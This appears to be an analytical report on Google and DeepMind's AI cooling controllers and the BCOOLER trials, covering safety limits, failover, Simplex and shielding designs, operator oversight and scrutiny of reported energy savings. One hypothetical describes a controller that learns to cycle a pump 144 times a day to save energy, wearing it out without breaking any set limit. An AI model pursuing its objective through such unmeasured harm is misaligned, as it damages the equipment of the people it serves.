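where T is the temperature of the tower water in °F. The ordinary rules use 78°F, at which the plant draws 584.5 kW. With no limit, a controller would choose 65°F and save 84.5 kW. If it may go no lower than 70°F, it saves 72 kW, or 85 percent as much, because power changes little near the best setting. With a lower limit of 75°F it saves only 34.5 kW, or 41 percent as much. A moderately narrow range can therefore be cheap, but a range that barely departs from the old rules gives up most of the benefit.

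The difference between the savings in Google's two announcements doesn't show how much energy saving was given up by keeping the limits narrow. Evans and Gao reported 40 percent less energy for cooling in 2016, and Gamble and Gao reported an improvement of around 30 percent in 2018. The first figure is for total cooling energy and the second for energy per ton of cooling, and they come from different tests. The 2018 figure had risen from 12 percent over nine months, and Gamble and Gao still described wider limits as a future step, so much of that improvement probably came from better choices within the narrow range.

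A narrow range also limits what the controller can learn. Data from inside the range is weak evidence of how the plant would behave outside it, so Google could not have used those records alone to calculate the lost savings or confirm that wider limits would be safe. It would have had to test each extension on a working data center.

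## Verification, fallback and operator override

Gamble and Gao list eight protections for Google's 2018 system besides the narrow operating range, most of them in a single line. Each works before an action is taken, during operation or after a problem occurs, and this timing largely determines which faults it can catch.

| When it acts | Mechanism | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
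| Before an action | Uncertainty estimation | Settings whose effects the networks can't predict with confidence | A confident prediction that is wrong |
| Before an action | Two-layer verification | An instruction outside the limits in the cloud or on site | A harmful instruction inside both sets of limits |
| During operation | Continuous monitoring | A reading that breaks a limit | A false reading, or damage that no sensor measures |
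| During operation | Constant communication | A broken link between the cloud and the plant | Wrong data that arrives on time |
| After a problem | Automatic failover to a neutral state | AI control that would otherwise continue after a violation | A problem that breaks no limit |
| After a problem | Smooth transfer | A sudden change of settings that strains the machines | A hazard that needs a sudden change |
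| After a problem | Backup rules | The loss or failure of the AI | A broken machine or sensor that the rules also rely on |
| After a problem | Human override | Trouble that a person recognizes and the software does not | Trouble that nobody notices |

Operators can use the override at any time, though they will usually have a reason to only when something looks wrong.

Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state. It might mean every machine holds its last setting, which is safe only while the weather and the computing load stay about the same. Or it might mean fixed settings that supply more cooling than the building is likely to need, which wastes energy but stays safe for longer. In either case, the backup rules are the better long-term fallback because they respond to changing conditions.

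A smooth transfer protects the equipment but is slower. If the AI has set a chiller to 47°F and the rule-based setpoint is 43°F, an immediate drop of 4°F could send the compressor to full power. Lowering the setpoint by half a degree every five minutes avoids this but takes 40 minutes. If the plant left AI control because its water was too warm, the gradual transfer prolongs the problem.

### Two checks that can share an error

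Checking each instruction both in the cloud and on site protects against several faults. The local check can stop an instruction that a bug in the cloud let through or that the network garbled. It may also use newer information. If a technician takes a cooling tower out of service, the on-site computers may register this before anyone updates the list in the cloud.

The benefit of a second check depends on how often both checks fail together. If each check misses 1 percent of harmful instructions and the misses are independent, only 1 harmful instruction in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of each check's misses come from the same gap, such as a danger that the operators never thought of, about 1 in 200 gets past both, which is only half as many as would get past one check alone.

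The two layers of checks in Google's design could share an error in two ways. Some limits depend on the state of the plant, and both layers may check them using the same sensors. The people who wrote the two sets of limits may also have shared a mistaken understanding of the plant. For example, if they copied a wrong number from the same manual, both checks would enforce it.

Strigini (2007), in *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, reports that all the empirical evidence shows some protection against common failures when redundant software components differ. It is less clear how to make them differ enough. For a cooling plant, one option would be to base the cloud limits on the operators' experience and the local limits on the manufacturers' ratings for each machine, and to give the local layer its own thermometers. Google has not disclosed whether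 it did anything like this.

### The switch in BCOOLER

Luo and colleagues describe the transfer of control at their two commercial sites in more detail than Gamble and Gao do for the data centers. Each plant ran on its ordinary control rules by default. BCOOLER could send settings, but they took effect only after an operator of the building management system flipped a switch to enable AI control.

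Control could return automatically to the rule-based controls if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or if it failed to produce an action because of a software bug or conflicting limits. The DeepMind and Google team could also turn BCOOLER off by hand if its settings made them uncomfortable. Trane could turn it off too, and only Trane could turn it back on.

This makes it easy to leave AI control but requires a deliberate decision to return. If BCOOLER had resumed automatically once the readings were back within their limits, an uncorrected fault could have pushed them out again, and the plant might have switched back and forth between the two controllers. A manual restart gives people time to look for the cause. The plant loses some energy savings in the meantime, but it still has cooling.

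BCOOLER and the fallback rules controlled the plant on alternate days in trials that lasted three months, so the rules took over dozens of times. These planned transfers are good evidence that the fallback works from ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence that it works when the water is already too warm. Luo and colleagues left the two hours after each handover out of their energy comparison because the previous controller's effects on the plant could persist after the switch.

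When the AI runs a plant every day, the operators get no practice running it without the AI unless they schedule some. The plant's backup rules may also become outdated as people replace equipment, and nobody will notice until the rules are needed.

Even under well-maintained rules, sensor readings sometimes go outside their limits, as they did in BCOOLER's trials. Falling back on those rules therefore restores familiar behavior, which may still include some violations.

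### Four faults

Suppose all ten networks predict that the chilled water will peak at 44°F, below the 45°F limit, but the chosen settings will actually let it reach 47°F. Because the networks agree, the estimated uncertainty is low. Each setting is within its permitted range, so the instruction passes both layers of verification. Monitoring is the first safeguard that can respond, and only once the measured temperature passes 45°F. The plant then fails over, and rule-based control cools the water again. The safeguards shorten the violation but do not prevent it. That is acceptable if the temperature changes slowly and the operators set the limit well below the temperature at which damage occurs.

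The design handles a lost cloud connection better, because the sensors, the machines and the backup rules are all on site. The local control system only has to detect the loss, perhaps with a timer that returns the plant to the backup rules if no valid instruction arrives within, say, ten minutes. Gamble and Gao mention constant communication but do not explain how long the plant waits or what it does in the meantime.

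If sensor readings stop reaching the cloud while instructions still reach the plant, the controller may choose settings for conditions that have passed. BCOOLER filled short gaps in a sensor's record with an earlier reading, looking back over a period that engineers could adjust. This makes sense for a single missed reading, but a long look-back period would hide a broken link. The local system can guard against this by rejecting instructions computed from old readings.

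Faulty sensors are hard to handle. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose readings were physically impossible, jumped suddenly, or stayed stuck on one value. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during live control. The team found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or by investigating why the plant had removed it from control, so failovers also helped reveal faulty sensors.

An impossible value is easy to detect, but a sensor stuck at a plausible 44°F may not be. If the water warms to 48°F, the monitoring software still reads 44°F and does not trigger a failover. Switching to the backup rules may not solve the problem, because they may use the same sensor. Detecting this fault requires a second thermometer. The temperature at the servers' intakes would eventually rise, but only after the warm water had begun to warm the air.

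The last fault is a harmful action that breaks no limit. Suppose the controller learns to save a little energy by switching a pump on and off in alternate five-minute steps. The pump then starts 144 times a day, compared with perhaps twice under the rules, and wears out early. No automatic mechanism detects the problem, because the networks may predict the pump's power use perfectly, no sensor measures wear, the reward doesn't include it, and nobody has set a limit on pump starts. A person has to hear the pump or read its log. The fix is then simple, because software can enforce a limit on pump starts exactly, as it did for chillers at BCOOLER's sites.

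### Simplex and the timing of the switch

Control engineers had studied pairing a complicated controller with a simple backup long before Google did it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the approach in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper on whether building software in several different ways makes a system more reliable.

Sha's model of reliability, leaving out the constants for time and failure rate, is

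R = e^(−C/E)

where C is the complexity of a program and E is the effort spent developing it. Take C = 1 and E = 10. One program then works with probability 0.90. If three teams divide the same effort to write three versions, each works with probability 0.74, and a majority vote among them is right with probability only 0.83. But if a perfect test checks each version's answer and accepts any correct one, the probability rises to 0.98. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide presentation of the paper, notes that both calculations for three versions assume independent faults, and that Sha considered neither this assumption nor the perfect test easy to achieve. Sha concluded that a simple, reliable core matters more than the amount of diversity.

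The resulting design, called the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller that may be too complex to verify with a simple high-assurance controller. Decision logic chooses which one runs the plant. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Google's data centers have a similar structure, with the learned controller corresponding to the new flight software and the hand-written rules to the old control laws.

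The backup may be much less capable than the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) expresses the same principle by separating capability from authority. The learned controller may be more capable, but its authority over the machine remains conditional.

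Simplex has a stricter rule than Google's published design for when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every limit, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system within the limits from that state onward. Some admissible states are not recoverable. Suppose a server room has a limit of 27°C, the backup needs ten minutes to restore full cooling, and the room can warm by 0.2°C a minute until then. At 26°C the room is within its limit but could reach 28°C before full cooling returns, so it is recoverable only up to 25°C. If the decision logic checks every five minutes, the room could warm by another 1°C between checks, so the switch has to happen at 24°C.

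Google's failover, by contrast, acts when the AI "does violate" a constraint, and BCOOLER's acted only after a violation exceeded the tolerated amount. Foo compares waiting for the limit to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Google's approach can still be safe if the operators set the limits with enough margin. In the example, a failover limit of 24°C would have the same effect as a Simplex switch. Safety then depends on choosing the right margin, and Google has not published its margins or how it chose them.

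Simplex provides a proof that the margin is right. For an aircraft or a pendulum, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling while the backup is in control. Its contours enclose regions that the system can't leave under the backup, and the edge of the largest such region inside the limits becomes the boundary for switching. The guarantee holds whatever the complex controller did beforehand, provided the switch happens in time.

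Sha's 2008 paper adds that engineers must verify three properties of the simple part: faults in the complex software can't corrupt it, it runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design is meant to withstand. Google has not claimed to have proved any of these properties, or recoverability. Such a proof would be difficult for a cooling plant. Foo notes that chemical processes usually lack a precise model, so engineers may have to find their recovery region by experiment. BCOOLER's plants also lacked an accurate model. Operators could, for instance, measure how quickly a room warms when a chiller stops and set the failover temperature accordingly.

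The proof also depends on the plant continuing to behave as the model predicts. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can invalidate the proof. A chiller full of mineral scale removes less heat, so a room that was recoverable at 25°C last year may not be now. They add a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from its model and switches to a more robust backup when the difference gets too large. But they assume that no sensor or actuator fails, so their guarantee would not cover the stuck thermometer.

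Simplex researchers have focused less on returning control to the complex controller. In the traditional design, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the neural controller after it proposes an unsafe action, then let it resume control automatically. BCOOLER also retrained daily, but a person decided whether to restart it. That is probably the better choice for a building, where a few hours under the old rules waste only some energy.

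### Shielding and planning ahead

A shield is software that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places the shield either before or after the learner. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the learner's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. BCOOLER's pipeline has rough counterparts to both. The software removed forbidden candidates before choosing an action, and the building management system could modify that action before passing it to the equipment.

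When the local system replaces an action, the training data needs to record the replacement. If BCOOLER selected 47°F and the local system changed it to 45°F, recording 47°F would train the networks to associate that setting with the effects of 45°F. For this reason, Alshiekh and colleagues' learner receives the action that the shield carried out.

A shield differs from ordinary limits mainly in that it accounts for an action's later effects. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-liter hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second, while between 0 and 1 liter flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add as much as 6 liters before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93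 liters. A simple check on the current water level would allow the valve to open at 95 liters, and the tank could overflow within three seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating control as a game against the environment. They supply a simplified model of everything the environment might do, and an algorithm finds the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does within that model. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system in those states. For the water tank, the game has 602 states.

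The chiller that may switch only once every two hours poses the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a plant has two 500-ton chillers and cooling demand can rise by up to 120 tons an hour. Demand could rise by 240 tons before a stopped chiller may restart, so a shield would let the plant stop one chiller only if demand was 260 tons or less. BCOOLER's hand-written rules for the number of chillers had the same purpose but came with no such proof. The shield would be safer if 120 tons an hour really was the maximum, but it would often run two chillers when one would have been enough.

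Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a system with their shield never violates its specification as long as the environment behaves as modeled. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one permitted action, which BCOOLER's filters sometimes failed to do, and that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some behavior the model allows could then lead to a violation. Google has claimed none of these guarantees, though Gamble and Gao write that the local check keeps the system within local constraints. That is easy to believe for limits on settings, but it does not establish that the plant will still have a safe action available after a permitted setting.

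Building the model is the difficult part. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically and computes a shield from it before training begins. Its examples are small grid worlds where an agent must avoid lava or a pursuer, and the program that defines each world already contains all its rules. No such program exists for a chiller plant, but a shield for one limit needs a model of only what affects that limit. For a limit on the number of chillers, this might be the demand, which machines are running and how long ago each last switched on or off.

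Shields and Simplex enforce only the limits that somebody has written down. Neither would have protected the pump that starts 144 times a day, because in that example nobody had written a limit on pump starts.

### What operators can control

Gamble and Gao write that operators "are always in control" and can leave AI control at any time. Operators probably do have that authority, since a human override supersedes anything the AI does. But an override prevents harm only if an operator notices that something is wrong and acts before it causes damage.

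Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The operator is left mostly to monitor the system and take over if it fails, but the skills needed to take over fade when the machine does the daily work. Bainbridge found it ironic that a more advanced control system may make the operator's contribution more crucial.

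A cooling controller is hard to supervise because its harmful decisions may be rare and may not look harmful. It makes 288 decisions a day, so if 1 in 10,000 were harmful, one would occur about every five weeks. Once operators have seen a few odd settings save energy, another odd setting is weak evidence of a fault. They will usually be right to leave it alone, which makes the rare harmful setting harder to catch.

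Operators can also trust the software too little. Zhang and colleagues cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024. They attribute most of the decline to growing awareness that AI can introduce new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand. In a plant with working backup rules, a distrustful operator who often turns off the AI wastes some energy. Too much trust can do more damage, because a harmful setting stays in force.

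The best reply to Bainbridge's concern is that Google's fallback passes control to older automation, so it does not depend on fast human reactions. The danger is greatest when automation fails and a person must suddenly run the process by hand. At Google, the local system checks each instruction, monitoring triggers the failover and the rules run the plant, all without waiting for an operator. A violation should therefore get the same response at any hour. People set the limits beforehand, investigate afterward and decide when to turn the AI back on, and they can take hours or days over this.

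Automatic exit from AI control works well for faults that the software can detect. A stuck sensor or an overworked pump doesn't trigger it, so the plant depends on somebody noticing. An operator doesn't need to react quickly to the pump, which might take weeks to wear out, but does need to know how often a pump should start. People gained much of that knowledge by running plants under the old rules. Operators who have only ever supervised the AI may find it harder to write good limits or to judge whether a fault has gone away.

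Scheduled reviews suit people better than constant watching. For example, the regular comparisons between BCOOLER and the rules revealed mistakes in the limits without anyone having to catch them within five minutes. Zhang and colleagues have experts verify their digital twin's results before deployment, though they see only the effects the twin can predict. Occasional planned days under the ordinary rules would give operators practice and test the backup.

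Google's list also leaves open whether the local limits apply to a person's commands. Sha's 2008 paper treats people as components that nobody can verify. In one of its examples, a pump lets a surgical patient request more morphine, and the system must stay safe whatever the patient does. By that reasoning, the local system should check an operator's settings as well as the AI's, since a tired operator can also type a wrong number. But if nobody could bypass the limits, operators would be unable to act when a limit was wrong.

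## What the energy savings figures measure

DeepMind and Google have published three sets of energy savings for the controllers covered here. The figures range from 9 to 40 percent, but they measure different quantities against different baselines. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), a briefing for data center operators, such differences are common in the industry, and reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. Google's 40 percent figure from 2016 is still the best-known benchmark, according to the same briefing.

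| | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 percent and 15 percent less | 12 percent better, rising to about 30 percent | 9 percent and 13 percent less |
| Quantity | Cooling energy (40) and PUE overhead (15) | Cooling energy per ton of cooling (kW/ton) | Energy use of the chiller plant |
| Baseline | Not stated; a graph compares hours with and without recommendations | Performance before AI control | Trane's hand-written rules, after tuning |
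| Sites | One live data center | "Multiple" data centers | A university and a commercial building |
| Duration | Not stated; the graph covers one day | September 2017 to July 2018 | Three months at each site |
| Published by | Google and DeepMind, in an announcement | Google and DeepMind, in an announcement | DeepMind, Google and Trane, in a technical paper |

None of these includes the 9 percent that Lazic and colleagues estimated for the fans and valves on a server floor.

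### The 2016 figures

Near the start of their announcement, Evans and Gao put the saving in cooling energy at "up to 40 percent", which is a maximum. Later they write that the system could "consistently achieve" 40 percent, which sounds like the usual result. They published no data that would show which is right.

The graph of a typical test day shows PUE falling when the team turned the recommendations on and rising when they turned them off. This is good evidence that the recommendations had an effect, because new equipment can't explain a change that reverses within hours, and the weather is unlikely to have changed both times.

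The graph is weaker evidence for the size of the effect. Google chose the day, and one day can't represent a year. Stored heat may also have widened the gap. If the recommended settings let the water loops warm slightly, the cooling plant would have had to remove that heat after the switch to the ordinary rules, and PUE would have been higher than usual for a while.

The 15 percent refers to PUE overhead. Evans and Gao don't give the site's PUE, so take 1.12, the average for Google's large data centers at the time. For every 100 kWh of computing, such a site uses 12 kWh on everything else. A 15 percent cut gives

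overhead: 0.12 × 0.85 = 0.102

PUE: 1.102

saving in total energy: (1.12 − 1.102) / 1.12 ≈ 1.6 percent

The two percentages also imply how much of the overhead was cooling. If a 40 percent cut in cooling produced the whole 15 percent cut in overhead, then

0.40 × cooling's share = 0.15, so cooling's share = 37.5 percent

Cooling therefore took 4.5 of the 12 kWh and fell to 2.7. The other 7.5 kWh, which included electrical losses, stayed the same.

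That share depends on what a company counts as overhead. According to the notes to its 2013 figures, Google included substations, transformers, water treatment plants, offices, cafeterias and gyms. It estimated that a narrower count would have given a PUE of 1.06 or less. With an overhead of 6 kWh, the same saving of 1.8 kWh would have been a 30 percent cut.

Many readers took the 15 percent to mean a reduction in total energy use. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) reported that Google had reduced "overall energy usage by 15 percent". Priestley, in a 2018 article for the technology site Digit, quotes DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman projecting a 15 percent reduction in the annual energy use of all Google's data centers.

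A data center with a PUE of 1.12 cannot cut its total energy use by 15 percent by reducing overhead alone. It uses 112 kWh for every 100 kWh its computers use, so eliminating the overhead completely would save only 12 kWh, or 10.7 percent.

The misreading would be close to the truth at a less efficient data center. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* says cooling typically uses 30 to 40 percent of a data center's electricity, so cutting cooling energy by 40 percent would save 12 to 16 percent of the total. In the example above, cooling uses about 4 percent of the total, so the same cut would save only about 1.6 percent.

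A small percentage can still be a lot of electricity. Google's data centers used 42 TWh in 2025, according to S&P Global, so a 1.6 percent saving across all of them would be roughly 0.7 TWh. But Google has never reported that all its sites saved as much as the test site did.

### The 2018 graph

Gamble and Gao switched to kW/ton, which leaves out electrical losses and the energy used by cafeterias. A 30 percent improvement means that a plant that drew 500 kW for a certain amount of cooling now draws 350 kW. The same improvement would save 1.35 of the 4.5 kWh used for cooling in the example, or 1.2 percent of the site's total energy.

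This measure improves in cold weather regardless of who or what runs the plant. Gamble and Gao compare the controller with a "historical baseline before AI control", but they don't give the baseline's dates or mention any adjustment for weather. They also don't say whether the baseline includes months when operators were following the 2016 system's recommendations. If it does, the 30 percent is in addition to whatever those recommendations saved.

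Gamble and Gao's graph shows the improvement growing from about 12 percent in September 2017 to about 29 percent in July 2018. They attribute the growth to learning from more data. However, each point on the graph summarizes the previous twelve months, and such a figure can rise even if the controller never gets better.

Suppose the first point covers twelve months before automatic control, when the plants were already 12 percent better than the baseline. The automatic controller then starts, and it is 36 percent better from its first day. Each month, one old month drops out of the window and a month of automatic control replaces it. After nine months the average is

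(3 × 12 + 9 × 36) / 12 = 30 percent

In this possible reading, the savings figure rises by 2 points every month before reaching its final level, even though the controller has learned nothing. Google has not explained what the window contains, so the reading is unconfirmed.

The window may instead contain only months of automatic control. In that case, the early points rest on very little data. For the average to climb steadily from 12 to 30 percent in nine months, the ninth month alone must have been about 46 percent better than the baseline. That would be a remarkable result for a system that Google was restricting to a narrow operating range.

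The controller probably learned something, since operator Dan Fuenffinger saw it start using a new winter strategy. But the graph can't show how much of the rise in savings from 12 to 30 percent came from learning, so the rise is weak evidence that the controller improved. The 30 percent average covers as much as a year, which makes it better evidence of savings than one test day.

The graph's second line, the number of "training examples", doesn't help much. Gamble and Gao don't define an example, and the count grows far faster than one per plant every five minutes. In mid-2018 Google published PUE figures for 14 campuses. If each campus had one plant, every five-minute snapshot would have to count as more than 50 examples to match the graph, or somewhat fewer if some campuses have several plants. A count of accumulated data also rises whether or not the data is useful, so the fact that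 both lines improve over time doesn't show that one caused the other.

### The 2022 trials

Luo and colleagues' result is the only one of the three with a published trial design. They ran one trial on a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other on a plant that served a commercial building with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran each plant on alternating days, so both controllers worked in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation also gave each controller every day of the week once every two weeks, which matters in buildings whose demand follows a weekly pattern. The team left out the two hours after each handover, about a twelfth of the data.

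Alternation doesn't make the conditions identical, so the team also sorted the hours into buckets by outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the two controllers only within a bucket, then averaged the differences, weighting each bucket by the time spent in it. Invented figures for a trial of 200 hours show why this is necessary:

| Conditions | Rules | BCOOLER | Saving | Hours under rules | Hours under BCOOLER |
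|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, low load | 300 kW | 270 kW | 10 percent | 40 | 60 |
| Hot, high load | 600 kW | 570 kW | 5 percent | 60 | 40 |

Without the buckets, the rules average 480 kW and BCOOLER averages 390 kW, an apparent saving of 19 percent. More than half of that comes from BCOOLER happening to run in more favorable weather. Each bucket covers 100 hours in total, so the bucketed saving is 7.5 percent.

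Even then, the averaging method matters a little. In the example, averaging the power instead of the percentages gives 450 kW against 420 kW, a saving of 6.7 percent. Luo and colleagues don't specify which they averaged. Averaging percentages would give BCOOLER a higher figure, because its percentage savings were larger when the building needed less cooling.

Trane's rules were a strong baseline because the partners had tuned them while preparing the plants for AI control. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more energy at an average plant. That is likely, but tuning the rules without adding AI would achieve some of the extra saving.

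BCOOLER's advantage was largest when the weather was cool and the load was low. Luo and colleagues suggest that on hot, busy days the machines run close to full capacity, leaving fewer ways to divide the work among them. Their chart of savings by weather and load covers July 19 to November 1, 2021, so it includes no winter or spring. They think the savings are more likely to hold year-round because the trials covered a range of weather. A full year could still give a different figure, because a plant in free cooling runs under different constraints and doesn't have to balance cooling tower use against compressor use.

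The cumulative saving at one site grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons, but couldn't separate their effects: BCOOLER had more data, the team fixed software faults along the way, and autumn weather left more room for improvement. Google's 2018 graph might also reflect several causes, though the company's announcement mentions only the additional data.

The trials also leave some uncertainty about the buildings' total energy use. BCOOLER's objective covered the chiller plant's energy use, which doesn't include the fans that blow air through the building. BCOOLER sometimes supplied warmer water than the rules did. Warmer water cools the air less, so the fans may have had to move more air, and a figure for the plant would not include their extra power. Luo and colleagues don't report whether this happened, and they give no margin of error for the 9 and 13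 percent savings.

The commercial results are still the most trustworthy of the three, because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season and the comparison accounts for weather and load. But the commercial plants had newly tuned rules, changeable demand and more equipment to coordinate. Any of these could have affected the saving, so a similar trial at Google would not necessarily have cut its 30 percent figure to about 10. Google could have run an alternating trial at its data centers, since its operators can switch to the ordinary rules at any time, but it has not published one.

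### Where the savings came from

The 2016 system taught operators to spread the cooling load across more equipment. For cooling towers, the saving follows from the cubic relation between a fan's speed and its power. If one tower at full speed draws P₁, then N towers that share the same airflow each run at 1/N of full speed, and together they draw

N × P₁ × (1/N)³ = P₁ / N²

With a 40 kW fan in each tower, one tower draws 40 kW, two draw 10 kW in total and three draw 4.4 kW in total. The second tower saves 30 kW and the third only 5.6 kW more.

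Real machines save somewhat less than the formula predicts. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* explains that valves and changes in motor efficiency can shift the exponent for pumps away from 3, and it also tests exponents of 2.5 and 2. With those exponents, two machines sharing the work of a 40 kW one would draw 14 kW or 20 kW instead of 10 kW.

The saving also requires the machines to slow down. Gao found in 2014 that running more water pumps at an unchanged speed increased a data center's overhead, and that running more chillers raised PUE because each worked at a lower, less efficient load. A controller has to choose which machines to spread the load across and when. But once operators learn the principle, they can write much of it into the ordinary rules and keep that part of the saving with the AI turned off.

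Fuenffinger's example was colder than normal water in winter. Gamble and Gao don't explain how it saved energy, but reduced pumping is a likely explanation. Water carries away heat in proportion to its flow times its rise in temperature. Water that arrives at 60°F and leaves at 70°F warms by 10°F. If cold weather lets the towers supply it at 55°F with little extra fan power, and it still leaves at 70°F, it warms by 15°F and each gallon absorbs 50 percent more heat. The plant then needs only two thirds of the flow, and under the cubic law the pumps draw about 30 percent of their former power.

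This can be true even though warmer tower water lowered PUE in the experiment in Gao's paper. Warmer water saves fan power at the towers and colder water can save power elsewhere, so the better choice depends on which saving is larger in the current weather. Towers can also ice up in winter. Gao's site then used dry coolers, which were less efficient and raised its PUE slightly on the coldest days.

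At the commercial sites, BCOOLER saved energy by making the condenser water colder, which reduced the work the chillers had to do. A chiller moves heat from the chilled water to the warmer condenser water, and an ideal compressor's work is proportional to the temperature gap between them. With chilled water at 44°F, cooling the condenser water from 85°F to 75°F narrows the gap from 41°F to 31°F and cuts the ideal work by 24 percent. A real compressor saves a smaller fraction because it works across a wider gap, since heat flows only if the refrigerant is colder than the chilled water and hotter than the condenser water. There is a net saving as long as the chillers save more power than the tower fans add.

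In the data that Luo and colleagues plot, Trane's rules kept the condenser water setpoint constant, while BCOOLER varied it and set it lower on average. The plant used less total power at the lower setpoints. Luo and colleagues selected a few moments with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of chillers running, which makes the comparison fairer, but the result is still a correlation in a small sample.

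BCOOLER saved some energy by compensating for a chiller thermometer that read 2°F high. Recalibrating the thermometer would have saved the same amount under the old rules. The trials don't show how much of the 9 and 13 percent savings came from this or any other single strategy.

### Google's fleet-wide PUE

If the controllers saved a great deal at many sites, one might expect to see it in the average PUE of all Google's large data centers. Google publishes this every quarter as an average over the preceding twelve months:

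| Period | Fleet-wide PUE |
|---|---|
| Start of 2013 to third quarter of 2017 | 1.12 |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 to third quarter of 2019 | 1.11 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to end of 2023 | 1.10, except 1.11 in one quarter |
| 2024 | 1.09 to 1.10 |
| 2025 and the latest figure, from early 2026 | 1.09 |

The overhead has fallen by a quarter since 2013, from 0.12 to 0.09, and total energy per unit of computing has fallen by 2.7 percent. A 15 percent cut in overhead at every site would have lowered the average from 1.12 to 1.102, which Google would have published as 1.10. The table is therefore compatible with large savings from the controllers, but equally with none, because the fleet had improved faster without them. Gao gives averages of 1.21 for 2008 and 1.12 for 2013.

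The twelve-month average first fell in the fourth quarter of 2017, to 1.11 after five years at 1.12. The timing is suggestive because the drop came just after the start of Gamble and Gao's graph, but most of those twelve months came before September. The quarterly figures for the second and third quarters of 2017 were also already 0.01 lower than a year earlier. The recommendations might have contributed to that, as might many other changes. Rounding also makes small changes hard to interpret, since one step of 0.01 is about 8 percent of the overhead. In August 2018, Electronics Cooling wrote that the average still hovered around 1.12.

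Weather and computing load affect PUE more than any cooling setting that Gao examined. In his model, PUE fell quickly as load rose to about 70 percent of the maximum, then leveled off. Google reported that one facility averaged 1.31 over 2015 and attributed this to low load. New sites often start with a high PUE, partly for the same reason. The Eemshaven campus in the Netherlands had a PUE of 1.22 in the first quarter of 2017, when Google first listed it, and 1.10 in the next quarter. Refurbishment can lower PUE by a similar amount. After work on their cooling systems, two sites' first-quarter PUEs fell from 1.22 and 1.19 in 2011 to 1.14 in 2012, years before DeepMind was involved.

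PUE also depends on the cooling method. Evaporating water on site can often lower it, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a comparison of large data center operators. A company could therefore improve its average PUE by using more water, without changing its control software.

The fleet has also changed. S&P Global reports that Google's data centers used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2022, so growth since 2022 accounts for most of the energy use behind the latest average. Some of that growth is in very efficient new buildings, which lower the average. The campus in Lancaster, Ohio, for example, had a PUE of 1.04 in the first quarter for which Google listed it.

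Following one site over time avoids the problem of a changing fleet, but Google has not disclosed which campuses use the controller or when each one started. The closest available case is Iowa, where Gao tested the recommendations with operators in 2016. Google lists two facilities there, both in Council Bluffs. Between mid-2016 and early 2026, twelve-month PUE rose from 1.10 to 1.11 at one and fell from 1.12 to 1.08 at the other.

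## Commercial systems that followed

Google has not published how many of its data centers use the cooling controller. In 2016, ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* reported that Google planned to run DeepMind's software at all its data centers starting in 2017. In 2018, Gamble and Gao said only that "multiple" data centers were using it.

The software was still adjusting the cooling in July 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls* (2022). Engineer Peter Pellerzi described it in Google's 2025 podcast, which is the latest confirmation, so the company probably still runs it. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the fleet's average PUE for 2025 without mentioning the controller. The published highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) don't mention it either, and attribute avoided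 emissions to efficient hardware, efficient software and clean energy. These omissions are weak evidence that anything has changed, because Google has less reason to publicize a system that has run for eight years.

The trade press has been less cautious. Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote that Google had used DeepMind's networks across its global fleet from 2016, cutting cooling energy by 40 percent and improving overall PUE by 15 percent. Google reported the 40 percent cut for a test at one live site, and the 15 percent was a reduction in PUE overhead rather than in PUE as a whole.

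### Google Cloud and Trane

Bloomberg reported that by July 2022 Google had also begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers, but it did not name the product or any customer, or give any results. BCOOLER, Google's joint project with Trane, is the best public guide to the limits and fallback such a service might have, although Bloomberg does not connect the two.

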